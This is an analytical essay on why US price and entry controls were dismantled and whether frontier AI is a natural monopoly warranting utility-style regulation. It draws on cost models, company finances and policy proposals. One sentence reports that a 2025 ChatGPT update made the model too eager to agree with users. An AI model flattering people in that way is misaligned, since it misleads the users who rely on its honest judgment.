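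In 2025 PPL in Pennsylvania and Exelon, which owns utilities in several PJM states, argued that states should let regulated utilities own power stations again and recover the cost from customers. Averch and Johnson's formula implies that a utility that earns more than its cost of capital has a reason to want this whether or not the plants are needed. Regulated ownership would make investment easier to finance and weaken the utilities' interest in high wholesale prices. But if demand falls short of forecasts, customers would pay for idle plants, as Californians paid for the nuclear plants whose costs the rate freeze was meant to recover.

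## Why the controls were abandoned when they were

Price ceilings, trucking certificates and limits on railroad closures did damage for decades before Congress removed them. Moore's *Rail and Truck Reform* reports that economists began to argue that trucking was naturally competitive almost as soon as the 1935 Act passed. Much of the system then ended quickly, and fully regulated industries' share of US gross national product fell from 17 percent in 1977 to less than 9 percent in 1988, according to NBER's *How Deregulation Spurs Growth*. An explanation has to account for both the long delay and the sudden change.

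### Regulation as a political bargain

The traditional view was that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly, which implies that controls should end when new technology or new competitors remove the failure. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued instead that politicians supply regulation in exchange for votes and money. He argued that producers usually win because each has a lot at stake. If a rule adds $2 a year to the bills of 80 million households and gives the $160 million to 20 companies, each company gains $8 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each household has little reason to fight over $2.

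Baily's *Summary of the Papers* (1989), an introduction to a set of Brookings studies, describes how other economists developed the idea. Richard Posner objected that regulated companies often had to serve some customers at a loss, as railroads did with passenger trains, which made little sense if producers controlled the regulator. Sam Peltzman answered in 1976 with a model in which politicians court both sides. The regulator chooses the price p that maximises political support M. Support falls as the price rises, because customers resent it, and grows with the industry's profit π. At the best price for the regulator,

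(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The left side is the support the regulator gains from producers when the price rises a little, and the right side is the support it loses from customers. At the monopoly price, a small increase adds nothing to profit, so the left side would be zero. The regulator therefore sets a price below the monopoly price.

Gary Becker added in 1983 that waste limits how much regulation can take from customers. Suppose customers buy 100 units at $10 each, which just covers the cost of production, and each $1 increase in price reduces sales by 5. The first $1 increase brings producers $95 and costs customers $97.50. The fifth brings producers $55 and costs customers $77.50. The difference between what customers lose and what producers gain is waste, and as it grows, customers have more reason to organise and producers have less to defend.

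### Whether the protected income had gone

Peltzman's *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) tested the theory on the industries that Congress and the agencies had deregulated. If regulation is a bargain, it should end when the income it protects becomes too small to be worth defending. The table gives Peltzman's findings, as Baily reports them.

| Industry | What had happened to the protected income | Does the theory fit? |
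|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Trucks took the profitable traffic, and by the early 1970s regulation was costing railroads money | Yes |
| Airlines | Owners and workers gained about 10 percent of revenue until the late 1960s, then airlines spent the gain on extra flights | Yes |
| Stockbroking | Brokers spent their fixed commissions on free research for large clients, who also found ways to trade off the New York exchange | Yes |
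| Banking | Market interest rates rose far above the legal ceilings, and depositors withdrew their money | Yes |
| Trucking | Union drivers still earned over 30 percent more than they otherwise would have, and the premium was growing | No |
| Long-distance calls | Microwave links let rivals compete with AT&T | The traditional view fits better |

Railroads are the best case for the theory, but it does not explain why their deregulation came in 1980. Roger Noll and Michael Levine, who commented on Peltzman's paper, pointed out that railroads had been losing money for years before then. One change was that the government now owned Conrail, so the cost of the ICC's rules showed up as a federal loss. Langlois thinks this pushed the Carter administration toward reform as much as any preference for deregulation did.

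Airlines are harder to judge. The average share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s, which supports Peltzman's account. But Noll and Levine argued that the payoff from airline regulation was rising when it ended, and Peltzman thought the airline unions might still have been gaining.

Trucking is the clearest counterexample to the idea that controls were abandoned once the rents had gone. Operating certificates were still selling for large sums in 1976, so the rents remained. Peltzman suggested that trucking companies, as opposed to their drivers, were doing less well, partly because deregulated railroads were competing harder. But President Carter signed the trucking act in July 1980, three months before the Staggers Act loosened the controls on railroads.

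### Economists, politicians and inflation

The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk offered another explanation in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). They studied airlines, trucking and telecommunications, where well-organised industries lost to a barely organised public. They attributed the result to economists who agreed with one another, politicians who saw they could win credit by adopting the economists' case, and agency heads who began the reforms themselves. Noll's *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* also traces the changes of the late 1970s largely to economic research.

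The best example is a set of Senate hearings on airlines that Edward Kennedy chaired in 1975. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, planned them. Ellig (2020) recounts that Breyer limited complaints such as pets freezing in the baggage hold to one of the six days and spent the other five on how the Civil Aeronautics Board set fares and awarded routes. A full day went to flights within Texas and California, where fares were only 50 to 70 percent of those on regulated routes of similar length. The hearings also showed that regulation was failing by its own standard, because it had not stabilised the airlines' profits.

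Evidence of this kind also weakened the industry's main defence, that profits on busy routes paid for service to small towns. A supporter of reform quoted in Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation* asked each airline to list the communities that would lose service under competition. The routes at risk made up at most half of one percent of the airlines' business.

Economists had argued for deregulating trucking since the 1930s, and Langlois notes that every president since Eisenhower had favoured it. Inflation explains why politicians acted in the late 1970s. Voters were angry about rising prices, and deregulation was a way to lower some of them without spending money. It could also unite people who agreed on little else, from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to the National Association of Manufacturers.

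Presidents Ford and Carter also changed what would happen if Congress did nothing. Trucking's allies in Congress had protected the old rules by blocking bills. Ford and Carter appointed ICC commissioners who favoured competition and began to issue certificates freely, so those allies now needed to pass a law to stop the commissioners. Carter threatened to veto any bill that did not deregulate enough. The trucking companies and the Teamsters lobbied hard against deregulation but lost.

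These explanations work better together than alone. In railroads, banking and long-distance calls, bankruptcies, inflation or new technology had already made the old rules hard to sustain. Trucking had no crisis, so its reform depended much more on the people in office and might not have happened in a decade of stable prices.

### Why some controls stayed

Rent erosion and political skill help explain when reform came, but the traditional view better explains how far it went. Governments removed almost all price and entry controls where many companies could compete, as in trucking and airlines. Where part of an industry still looked like a natural monopoly, they deregulated the rest and kept regulating the pipes, wires or track. Politics also affected how far reform went, as when shippers who depended on one railroad persuaded Congress to keep limits on their rates in the Staggers Act.

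Safety rules stayed because competition does not remove the harms they address. Estimates of costs and benefits support treating them differently from economic controls. The White House budget office's *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (OMB, 1997) put the benefits of environmental and social regulation at about $300 billion a year and the costs at $200 billion. Economic regulation cost about $90 billion a year and had only nominal benefits. The office warned that such totals are a poor guide to any particular rule, and the value of safety rules did vary. *The Costs and Benefits of Regulation* (Guasch and Hahn, 1999) lists highway safety rules that cost $6 billion to $9 billion in 1988 and brought benefits of $25 billion to $46 billion. Workplace safety rules cost about the same, but their measured benefits were negligible.

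Kahn began loosening airline regulation slowly, to give companies time to adjust. Within months he concluded that running a half-deregulated system caused more trouble than it solved, as he wrote in *The Theory and Application of Regulation* (1986). *The Dynamics of Deregulation*, by de Figueiredo, Fine and Cross, reports a similar pattern in case studies of six industries. Where competition was already strong, a slow approach delayed the gains to consumers and created distortions. Freeing prices quickly can still hurt customers where competition is weak.

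### Cable television

Cable television shows what can happen when prices are freed before competitors arrive. In the 1970s and early 1980s, local governments gave cable companies exclusive franchises because they assumed cable was a natural monopoly. Ellig cites the economist Thomas Hazlett, who found lower prices and more channels where two systems competed. Most places had only one system when Congress freed cable rates in 1984. Rates rose, subscribers complained, and Congress controlled prices again in 1992. The 1996 Telecommunications Act freed the smaller systems immediately and scheduled most of the remaining controls to end by 1999.

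Cable companies could easily avoid the 1992 price controls by changing their bundles. Suppose a company charges $25 a month for 40 channels, and a regulator lowers the price to $22. If the company drops ten channels, the bill falls, but the price per channel rises from 62.5 to 73 cents. Rose summarises research by Gregory Crawford, who found that price regulation generally lowered cable prices but was also associated with lower quality and less investment. Competition from satellite and telephone companies may have helped viewers more. Winston thinks the 1992 controls probably left consumers worse off.

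The bargain theory fits these reversals well. Millions of subscribers noticed the same bill going up every month, which gave Congress a reason to side with them. Airline and trucking reform lasted longer, partly because new competitors and their customers would have lost out if the controls had returned. The Cato Institute notes that there has been no movement to bring back the Civil Aeronautics Board.

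### Kahn's argument from ignorance

Kahn had argued for deregulation, but he admitted in *Surprises of Airline Deregulation* (1988) that he had not foreseen the general move to hub-and-spoke networks, in which passengers change planes at a central airport. Linking ten cities directly takes 45 routes, while linking them through one of the ten takes nine. Connecting an eleventh city to all the others then takes only one more route. Before deregulation, the board had decided route by route which airline could fly where, and it had never designed such a network.

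Kahn had already answered the objection, arguing that if officials could not predict which routes would work best, that was a reason to leave the choice to competing airlines. A regulator that doesn't know how to design the best network can only keep a poor one in place. Competing airlines can try several designs at once, and the ones that fail lose money.

The argument has limits, some of which Kahn recognised. He had underestimated how hard it would be for new airlines to challenge an incumbent at its hub, and he said that, given the choice, he would probably have kept price ceilings on routes with only one carrier. Regulators' ignorance of the best network is no reason to let a monopolist charge what it likes. The argument also holds only if mistakes are easy to correct and harm mainly whoever makes them. This is true of choosing routes, where an airline's mistakes lose its own money,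 but not of maintenance, where they can kill passengers.

### How large the gains were

Winston's 1993 survey of the research estimated the gain from deregulation at $36 billion to $46 billion a year, in 1990 dollars. The survey's figure of a 7 to 9 percent improvement applies only to the part of the economy that the reforms affected. The gain was less than 1 percent of the whole economy's 1990 output of about $5.8 trillion.

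Guasch and Hahn give a similar figure, but it measures something different. Their table puts the cost of all federal regulation in the United States at 7.2 to 9.5 percent of the whole economy, and cites Winston's survey as one of its two sources. That total includes pollution rules, tax paperwork and money that only moves from one group to another. The same table puts the gain from further economic deregulation at 0.3 percent.

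Winston estimated in 1998 that consumers gained $50 billion a year, in 1996 dollars, from the deregulation of airlines, railroads and trucking alone. The estimate doesn't subtract workers' losses, and some of the gain came out of their pay, although Winston judged those losses to be at most a modest fraction of it.

Much economic regulation survived. Guasch and Hahn report that it still wasted about $45 billion in 1988, mostly through trade barriers, telephone regulation and farm price supports. It also moved $172 billion to $210 billion from some groups to others. This suggests that the money at stake in political fights over regulation was several times the waste, as one would expect from Stigler's theory. But several of the transfer figures rest on an assumption that transfers were three times the waste.

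Estimates for other countries are more recent but harder to interpret, because countries that deregulated also changed much else at the same time. Andrews, Égert and colleagues compared countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and estimated that deregulating network industries between 1980 and 2023 raised labour productivity by about 5 percent. *Measuring the Benefits of Deregulation*, an article from the free-market Center for Freedom and Prosperity, quotes the study.

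### The case against deregulation

Critics say the reformers focused on cheaper tickets and overlooked what the old system had provided. In a Washington Monthly essay, Phillip Longman argues that "regulated competition" gave companies steady profits to invest and obliged them to serve small cities on fair terms. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, makes a similar case about airlines in his book *Why Flying Is Miserable* (2023). In another Washington Monthly essay, Longman calls for a new federal agency to manage competition throughout transport.

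Longman claims that fares were already falling before deregulation. Airlines' real revenue per passenger mile fell by 1.8 percent a year from 1946 to 1978. A 1990 study by the Economic Policy Institute found that, after adjusting for fuel costs, fares fell faster in the decade before deregulation than in the decade after. By Kahn's figures, however, real fares fell 28.5 percent from 1976 to 1986, or about 3.3 percent a year, although the airlines could not sustain the price wars of 1986.

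Neither trend isolates the effect of regulation. In the earlier period, jets replaced propeller planes, a one-time change that greatly reduced costs. Winston cites his work with Steven Morrison, which accounted for the existing trend and found that deregulation made fares fall faster. The low fares within Texas and California are even stronger evidence.

The critics have a better case on concentration. Forty of the 100 largest US airports each had one airline with most of the traffic by 2015, and the four largest airlines had nearly two-thirds of the domestic market by 2021. Kahn answered early versions of this complaint by noting that the average route had more competing airlines in 1988 than under regulation, but the largest mergers came later. He also conceded that concentration raises fares, and blamed the government for failing to stop a single airline merger. Stricter merger policy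 would address the problem without bringing back route permits.

The complaint about airline deregulation with the most political force is that small places lost service. In 1986 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia apologised for voting for the airline act, saying that airlines had left the state and fares had at least doubled. Kahn answered that no community with a minimum level of certified service in 1978 had lost it, partly because of a federal subsidy. Weekly departures from the smallest towns had hardly changed by 1987, and those from somewhat larger ones had risen 42 percent. These figures do not really answer Byrd, because they leave out fares and the size of the planes. Winston reports that about 90 percent of the difference in gains between busy and quiet routes reflected the higher cost of serving quiet ones. Under the old rules, passengers on busy routes had paid that extra cost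 without being told.

Longman also credits the ICC with fair and equal freight rates. Wilson (2019), then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, gives a different picture in the speech *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*. In 1965 two railroads cut their rate for carrying steel from Pittsburgh to a factory in Kentucky to match a competing barge-and-truck service. The ICC rejected the cut as too low, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Wilson used the case to argue against applying similar rules to large technology companies.

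Nobody seriously disputes that some workers lost pay or jobs. Kahn called the pressure on airline wages an undeniable cost, but argued that the public should no more accept monopoly wages than monopoly profits. Airline employment rose by 39 percent between 1976 and 1986, but at lower pay. Railroad workers largely kept their wages but lost jobs, while much of truck drivers' loss was in pay.

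## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

Most of the price controls that survived deregulation cover pipes, wires and track that would be wasteful to duplicate. The case for controlling frontier AI companies' prices therefore depends largely on whether frontier AI is also a natural monopoly. Scholars disagree about whether it is, partly because the usual test is much easier to pass than it sounds.

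### The cost test

A market is a natural monopoly if its costs are subadditive. Write C(Q) for the lowest cost of producing a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the output that customers want between two companies. Suppose an AI company pays F to train a model and c to answer each query, so that C(Q) = F + cQ. One company that serves everybody spends F + c(Q₁ + Q₂). Two companies that each train a model spend 2F + c(Q₁ + Q₂). The single company is always cheaper by F, however small F is.

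A novel passes this test too, because the publisher pays the author once and prints copies cheaply. Nobody regulates novels as public utilities, because writing one costs little compared with what readers spend on books, and readers want more than one. Legal writers have also made the opposite mistake. McNish (2026) complains that they treat natural monopoly as a "unicorn" that exists in theory but never in practice.

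The size of F relative to demand matters more than whether frontier AI passes the test. If n companies serve the market, they spend (n − 1) × F more than one company would. Suppose answering all queries costs $5 billion. With F at $100 million, four companies spend $5.4 billion where one would spend $5.1 billion, or 6 percent more. With F at $10 billion, they spend $45 billion where one would spend $15 billion.

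F also limits how many companies can survive. In a standard textbook model, n equal companies share total customer spending S, and each keeps a fraction 1/n of its revenue after paying to serve its customers. Each company then has S/n² left to cover F, so the number that can break even is

n = √(S / F)

If customers spend $100 billion a year and F is $1 billion a year, the market can support ten companies. If F is $25 billion, it can support two. For a given F, spending has to quadruple for the market to support twice as many companies.

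Companies that compete harder than the model assumes may not cover F. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine one factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a rival built a second, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither company would recover the cost of its factory.

Goldstein and Salib add that the result can change once the first factory is full. Limited computing power can have the same effect. Suppose the training run costs $1 billion (F), and a company's own data centres can answer 100 billion queries at 1 cent each. Beyond that, each query costs 3 cents because chips and electricity are scarce. Answering 200 billion queries costs one company $5 billion. Two companies, each with data centres of that size, can do it for $4 billion, including the second training run.

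But this exception is weaker for AI than for ping-pong balls. A company can copy a trained model to any data centre, so the single company could rent its rival's machines at cost, answer all the queries for $3 billion and avoid the cost of a second training run. If chips are scarce for every company, c rises with total demand, and splitting the customers between two companies does not lower it.

### Why AI might tend toward monopoly

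In an early version of the argument, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania concluded in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are high and network effects are strong. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as others join. In AI, it would work through data, because more users provide more training material, which improves the model and attracts more users. Narechania conceded that developing software may look trivial next to building a power plant and an electric grid, so competition in software wastes less.

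Training costs have risen steeply since then. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly. GPT-4 had a clear technical lead at the time, and at the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, together had 69 percent of the generative AI market. A year later, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. The revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), described fierce competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of answering queries, but still warned of a future tendency toward natural monopoly.

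Korinek and Vipra's main reason is the growing scale of training. When they wrote, the computing power used to train frontier models had been growing about fourfold a year, and spending on it about threefold. As the fixed cost F grows, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. They thought this had already contributed to three deals in 2024, including one in which Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Demand was growing too, and they could not say whether it would outpace costs.

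One model can also serve many kinds of customer, from programmers checking code to people planning holidays, so a company that has paid for training can enter another line of business for the much smaller cost of adapting the model. A specialist would have to pay to train its own model or buy access to another company's.

Newcomers may find it hard to get data and staff. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler, while Google and Meta could train on material from their own platforms. Skilled researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay them more to move. Customers also tend to stay with a service they know.

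Korinek and Vipra's most distinctive worry is that a company with the best internal model can use it to develop the next one faster, which may widen its lead. None of the older industries had anything quite like this. In 2024 Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and leading developers now rely on AI for most of their new code.

Ownership links between AI developers and their suppliers are another concern. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trace a ChatGPT question through an OpenAI model and a Microsoft data centre to chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC. A supplier that also sells models can favour its own over those of the developers it supplies. Microsoft's investment made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft then began to develop competing models. Narechania and Sitaraman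 think the industry's structure changes slowly even though its technology changes fast, so waiting to intervene would mainly give the companies time to entrench themselves.

### Followers, data and differences between models

Goldstein and Salib reply that only the best model is expensive to train. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics have pointed out that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that the GPT-4 figure leaves out research too, and that other companies can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

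They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four. If the cost of laying railroad track had fallen that fast, they argue, a competitor could have built a second line a few years after the first for a small fraction of the price.

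This helps a follower reach a fixed level, but it does much less for one that wants to keep up with the leader. Suppose that spending on the leading models triples every year, as Korinek and Vipra's figures suggest, while the cost of matching any given model halves every eight months. Matching the best model of a year ago then costs about 12 percent of what the leader spends now, and matching the best model of six months ago costs about 34 percent. Both trends are rough and may have changed, but they suggest that a close follower needs a large budget too.

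Goldstein and Salib's case against the data argument is stronger. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress depends more on designing good problems than on collecting users' conversations. Training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT too eager to agree with people. Korinek and Vipra had already said that user data was not the main source of improvement. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, also calls the worry overstated. User data could become important again if models have to learn jobs that computers cannot easily simulate, such as an electrician's, which is Goldstein and Salib's example.

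Customers may also want more than one model. Some prefer Claude's manner or the code it writes, others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, and many businesses pay for several. The cost test assumes that two companies sell the same thing, so it overstates the waste of having both when their products differ.

Some research spending that looks like duplication also pays for a variety of approaches, because AI companies disagree about which methods will work. Goldstein and Salib say that the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies invest heavily in the methods they favor. Kahn made much the same argument about airline routes.

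### The billion-dollar figure and the 2026 accounts

Goldstein and Salib claim that fixed costs are modest relative to the cost of answering queries and to revenue. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and OpenAI's cost of answering queries at around $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, a second company that trained its own model would raise the total cost of serving the same customers by 17 percent, from $6 billion to $7 billion.

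The $1 billion figure for F is too low. As Korinek and Vipra note, published estimates of training cost usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it. A company also pays researchers and buys data, and it has to start on a successor almost at once because a leading model stays ahead for only a few months. A railroad could use the same track for decades, but an AI company has to pay the fixed cost of research every year.

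OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), so it spent about $21 billion. If answering queries took the same share of revenue as in Goldstein and Salib's figures, it cost about $4 billion, and everything else cost about $17 billion. Even if answering queries had used up all the revenue, OpenAI's other costs would have been $10.9 billion for the quarter, or about $44 billion a year at that rate.

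Some of that money goes to marketing and other non-research expenses. But Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute frontier companies' losses mainly to investment in research, development and growth. If they are right, F is probably tens of billions of dollars a year.

Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs. It had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter but returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. An article by 24/7 Wall St. (2026), *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127%*, links to a report that the loss was $567 million. In mid-October, the company had told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn*.

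Anthropic has also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic can use the same machines for research and for customers, so not all of this is F. But it agreed to these payments before it could know how much customers would buy.

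The formula gives a rough idea of how many such companies the market can support. At the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. A month earlier, OpenAI had given investors a figure $20 billion higher, so these numbers depend considerably on what a company chooses to count. If F is $40 billion a year, the two companies' combined revenue of $131 billion would support one or two companies, and four would need $640 billion.

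That estimate is pessimistic in two ways. It leaves out what customers pay Google and other developers, and it treats F as set by the technology, though companies partly choose it. They spend this much because their rivals do and because they expect far higher revenue later. If that revenue does not arrive, they can cut research in a way that a railroad could not cut its track. But some would probably leave the market or merge first, and the survivors would face less competition.

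### Developers, prices and open-weight models

The number of competitors has grown so far. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent.

The OECD also finds that the number of developers offering the best-performing model at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and that a model usually stays the best at its price for only a few months. Some of these models are cheap and only moderately capable, so the count does not mean that eight companies can build the most capable ones. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four that can, and the OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

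Falling prices are good evidence against monopoly today, but this evidence has two limits. The index measures the price of a token, the piece of a word that models process and companies charge for. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use many more tokens for each job, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls. Some prices may also be low because investors are covering losses. Competition among telephone companies also looked vigorous in the late 1990s, until the funding ran out.

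Open-weight models probably limit prices more than anything else does. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, any company with suitable computers can sell access to it, so the price soon falls to roughly the cost of running it. Frontier companies can then charge a premium only for what open-weight models cannot do. Goldstein and Salib say that open-weight models match the best models of six months earlier. But their source for that gap dates from November 2024, and their argument depends heavily on the gap staying small.

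It also depends on developers continuing to give models away. Meta published its Llama models partly because it earns its money from advertising and had started late, but in 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, without its parameters. Alibaba, by contrast, has given away Qwen models that other developers have adapted more than 150,000 times. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) explains why a developer might withhold a model's parameters. Openness attracts businesses that build on the model, but it also makes it easier for them to move to a rival's.

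Xu and colleagues also describe a kind of lock-in that does not depend on training data. A business that builds a product on one AI model learns that model's faults and writes its instructions and tests around them, and it would lose much of this work by switching. Their result comes from a mathematical model, so it shows how lock-in could arise but not how strong it is. The effect is weaker if knowledge of one AI model carries over easily to another.

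### Chips and cloud computing

Markets for the inputs to AI are more concentrated than the market for models. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, according to the OECD. The three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had 74 percent of their market. Monopoly can therefore exist in the AI industry even if model developers compete fiercely, much as gas producers competed while a single pipeline carried their gas.

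Nvidia's high market share does not prove that AI chips are a natural monopoly. Designing an advanced chip has a large fixed cost, and manufacturers get better with practice, so chips pass the cost test. But much of Nvidia's position comes from CUDA, the software platform that programmers use to write for its chips, because customers who switch have to adapt their programs. Google designs its own chips and trains its models on them, and Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Intel are all trying to reduce Nvidia's share, which would make little sense if one supplier were bound to win.

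Most of the cost of cloud computing is buildings, chips and electricity, which grow with the number of customers. A company that doubles its business needs roughly twice as many machines. Large cloud companies do save on software and purchasing, but demand is large enough to support several of them. Their market power comes less from these savings than from scarcity, since customers cannot quickly find another supplier when data centres are full, and from contracts that make leaving expensive. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. This spending adds capacity, but few other companies can match it.

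### Contestability

A market with only one seller can still have competitive prices if other firms can easily enter. The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this theory of contestable markets around 1980. Suppose a monopolist charges more than its average cost, c + F/Q. A newcomer can enter, charge slightly less, take the customers and leave with a profit when the monopolist cuts its price. Knowing this, the monopolist never raises its price above average cost. The theory holds only if the newcomer can recover its investment when it leaves and the monopolist responds too slowly to stop it.

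The threat of entry did not hold airline fares down nearly as well as actual competitors did. Airlines had seemed a perfect example of a contestable market because they can move their planes to another route if one fails, but an incumbent could match a new fare within hours and had the airport gates and connecting passengers that a newcomer lacked. Kahn would probably have kept price ceilings on routes with one carrier, which would be unnecessary if those routes were contestable.

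Frontier models fit the theory even less well. A company that leaves the market can resell or rent out its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on research and training, and its model loses most of its value within a year. Incumbents can also change their prices overnight. Korinek and Vipra take xAI, Elon Musk's company, as proof that the market is contestable, because its model was among the top three 17 months after the company was founded. That shows that a newcomer with enough money can catch up, but not that the threat of such an entrant would keep a monopolist's prices low.

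Hosting open-weight models comes much closer to the theory of contestable markets. A company can download the parameters, rent chips by the hour, sell access and stop when the business no longer pays. Since a new host has almost nothing to lose by trying, nobody can charge much above cost for long. This limits prices only for what open-weight models can do, which is one more reason the gap between them and the frontier matters.

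### The closest parallels

The table compares each layer of the industry with the older industry it most resembles.

| Layer | Main source of market power | Closest parallel | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Research spending that few companies can afford | Long-distance telephone service after rivals built their own networks | A network lasts for many years, a leading model for months |
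| Open-weight hosting | Little | Trucking without entry permits | The supply of models depends on developers who give them away |
| Chips | Software that ties customers to one supplier | Telephone equipment when AT&T controlled what could connect | No rule keeps rival chips out |
| Cloud computing | Scarce capacity and costly switching | Power stations in a tight electricity market | Customers can sign long contracts, and some build their own data centres |

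Frontier models are usually compared to railroads, which have a similar cost structure. But a coal shipper served by one railroad had no other way to move its coal, while most AI customers can reach several developers over the same internet connection. Railroads also competed hard where two served the same route. Present evidence therefore suggests that frontier AI is an oligopoly with high fixed costs and strong competition, not a natural monopoly of the kind that justified cost-of-service rates for gas pipelines and power lines.

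Several developments would weaken that conclusion. If research costs grew faster than customers' spending for some years, companies would have to merge or leave the market. A wider gap between the leader and its competitors would matter more, especially if the leader's own AI were doing the research and the leader kept its best model for internal use. If quality-adjusted prices rose after a competitor left, or a company's profits stayed high after it had paid for its research, that would be direct evidence of market power. It would also help to know how much large customers spend to switch models, because having four sellers in the market does little to protect a business that cannot leave its current one.

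## Proposals to regulate AI prices and access

Many supporters of utility-style regulation think having only a few sellers is enough to justify it, even if frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. They worry that those sellers will overcharge the businesses that build on their models, favour their own products, or cut off customers that become competitors. Their proposals range from equal-treatment rules to government-set prices and public ownership.

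### What "utility" means

In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an infrastructure conference that he saw "a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water". People would buy it from OpenAI on a meter, according to Dellinger's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* (2026). IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* says Altman was describing the sale of tokens. He meant a way of billing, not that a commission should approve OpenAI's prices. In September he compared a country that refused AI to one that refused electricity, but said governments could choose different regulations, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026).

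Lawyers use the word "utility" differently. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, points out that American utility law once covered grain elevators, wharves and blacksmiths as well as railroads and telephones. No fixed definition covered these businesses, but they usually provided a service that other businesses needed, and something limited competition, such as high fixed costs, network effects or the difficulty of switching. An oligopoly can qualify. Trucking also counted as a utility for 45 years, so a business can fit the legal tradition and still be a poor candidate for price control.

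McNish's *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* proposes a stricter test with five conditions. The asset must have economies of scale or network effects that do not run out, competing versions must differ little, and the asset must be separable from the rest of the company. It must also have looked like a monopoly for long enough, and regulating it must serve an important social purpose. Frontier models fail at least two of these conditions today, because customers see differences between them and the leader changes often.

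### Layers and tools

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They would mostly regulate the first three, on which applications depend. The table lists the main tools they propose.

| Tool | What it requires | Where it could apply | Older example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of business lines | A supplier may not compete with its own customers | Cloud companies, which could not also sell models or applications | A 1906 law against railroads carrying goods in which they had a stake |
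| Non-discrimination | Similar customers get the same terms, including the supplier's own businesses | Chips while they are scarce, cloud computing, data, models | Published railroad rates |
| Rate regulation | A regulator sets or approves the price | Services whose owner could use high prices to defeat equal access | Electricity rates |
| Interoperability | Customers can move between suppliers without rebuilding their systems | Cloud computing, and a common interface for models | Keeping a telephone number when changing company |
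| Public provision | The government offers a competing service | Cloud computing and data | City refuse collection alongside private firms |

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to non-discrimination because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can check what a company owns more easily than how it treats thousands of customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's list of papers, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, includes a plan for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

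Separation also has drawbacks. In the mathematical model of Xu and colleagues, a developer that merges with an application company stops charging it a fee, so the application company invests more in adapting the model. But the merged company gives up the chance to switch to a better-suited rival model. The merger raises welfare when experience with one model is very valuable, and can lower it when that experience matters less.

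A public service would limit private prices only for work it could do about as well. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a planned national research resource in the United States could end up buying capacity from the same large cloud companies. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public competitor would add much when private investors are already spending heavily.

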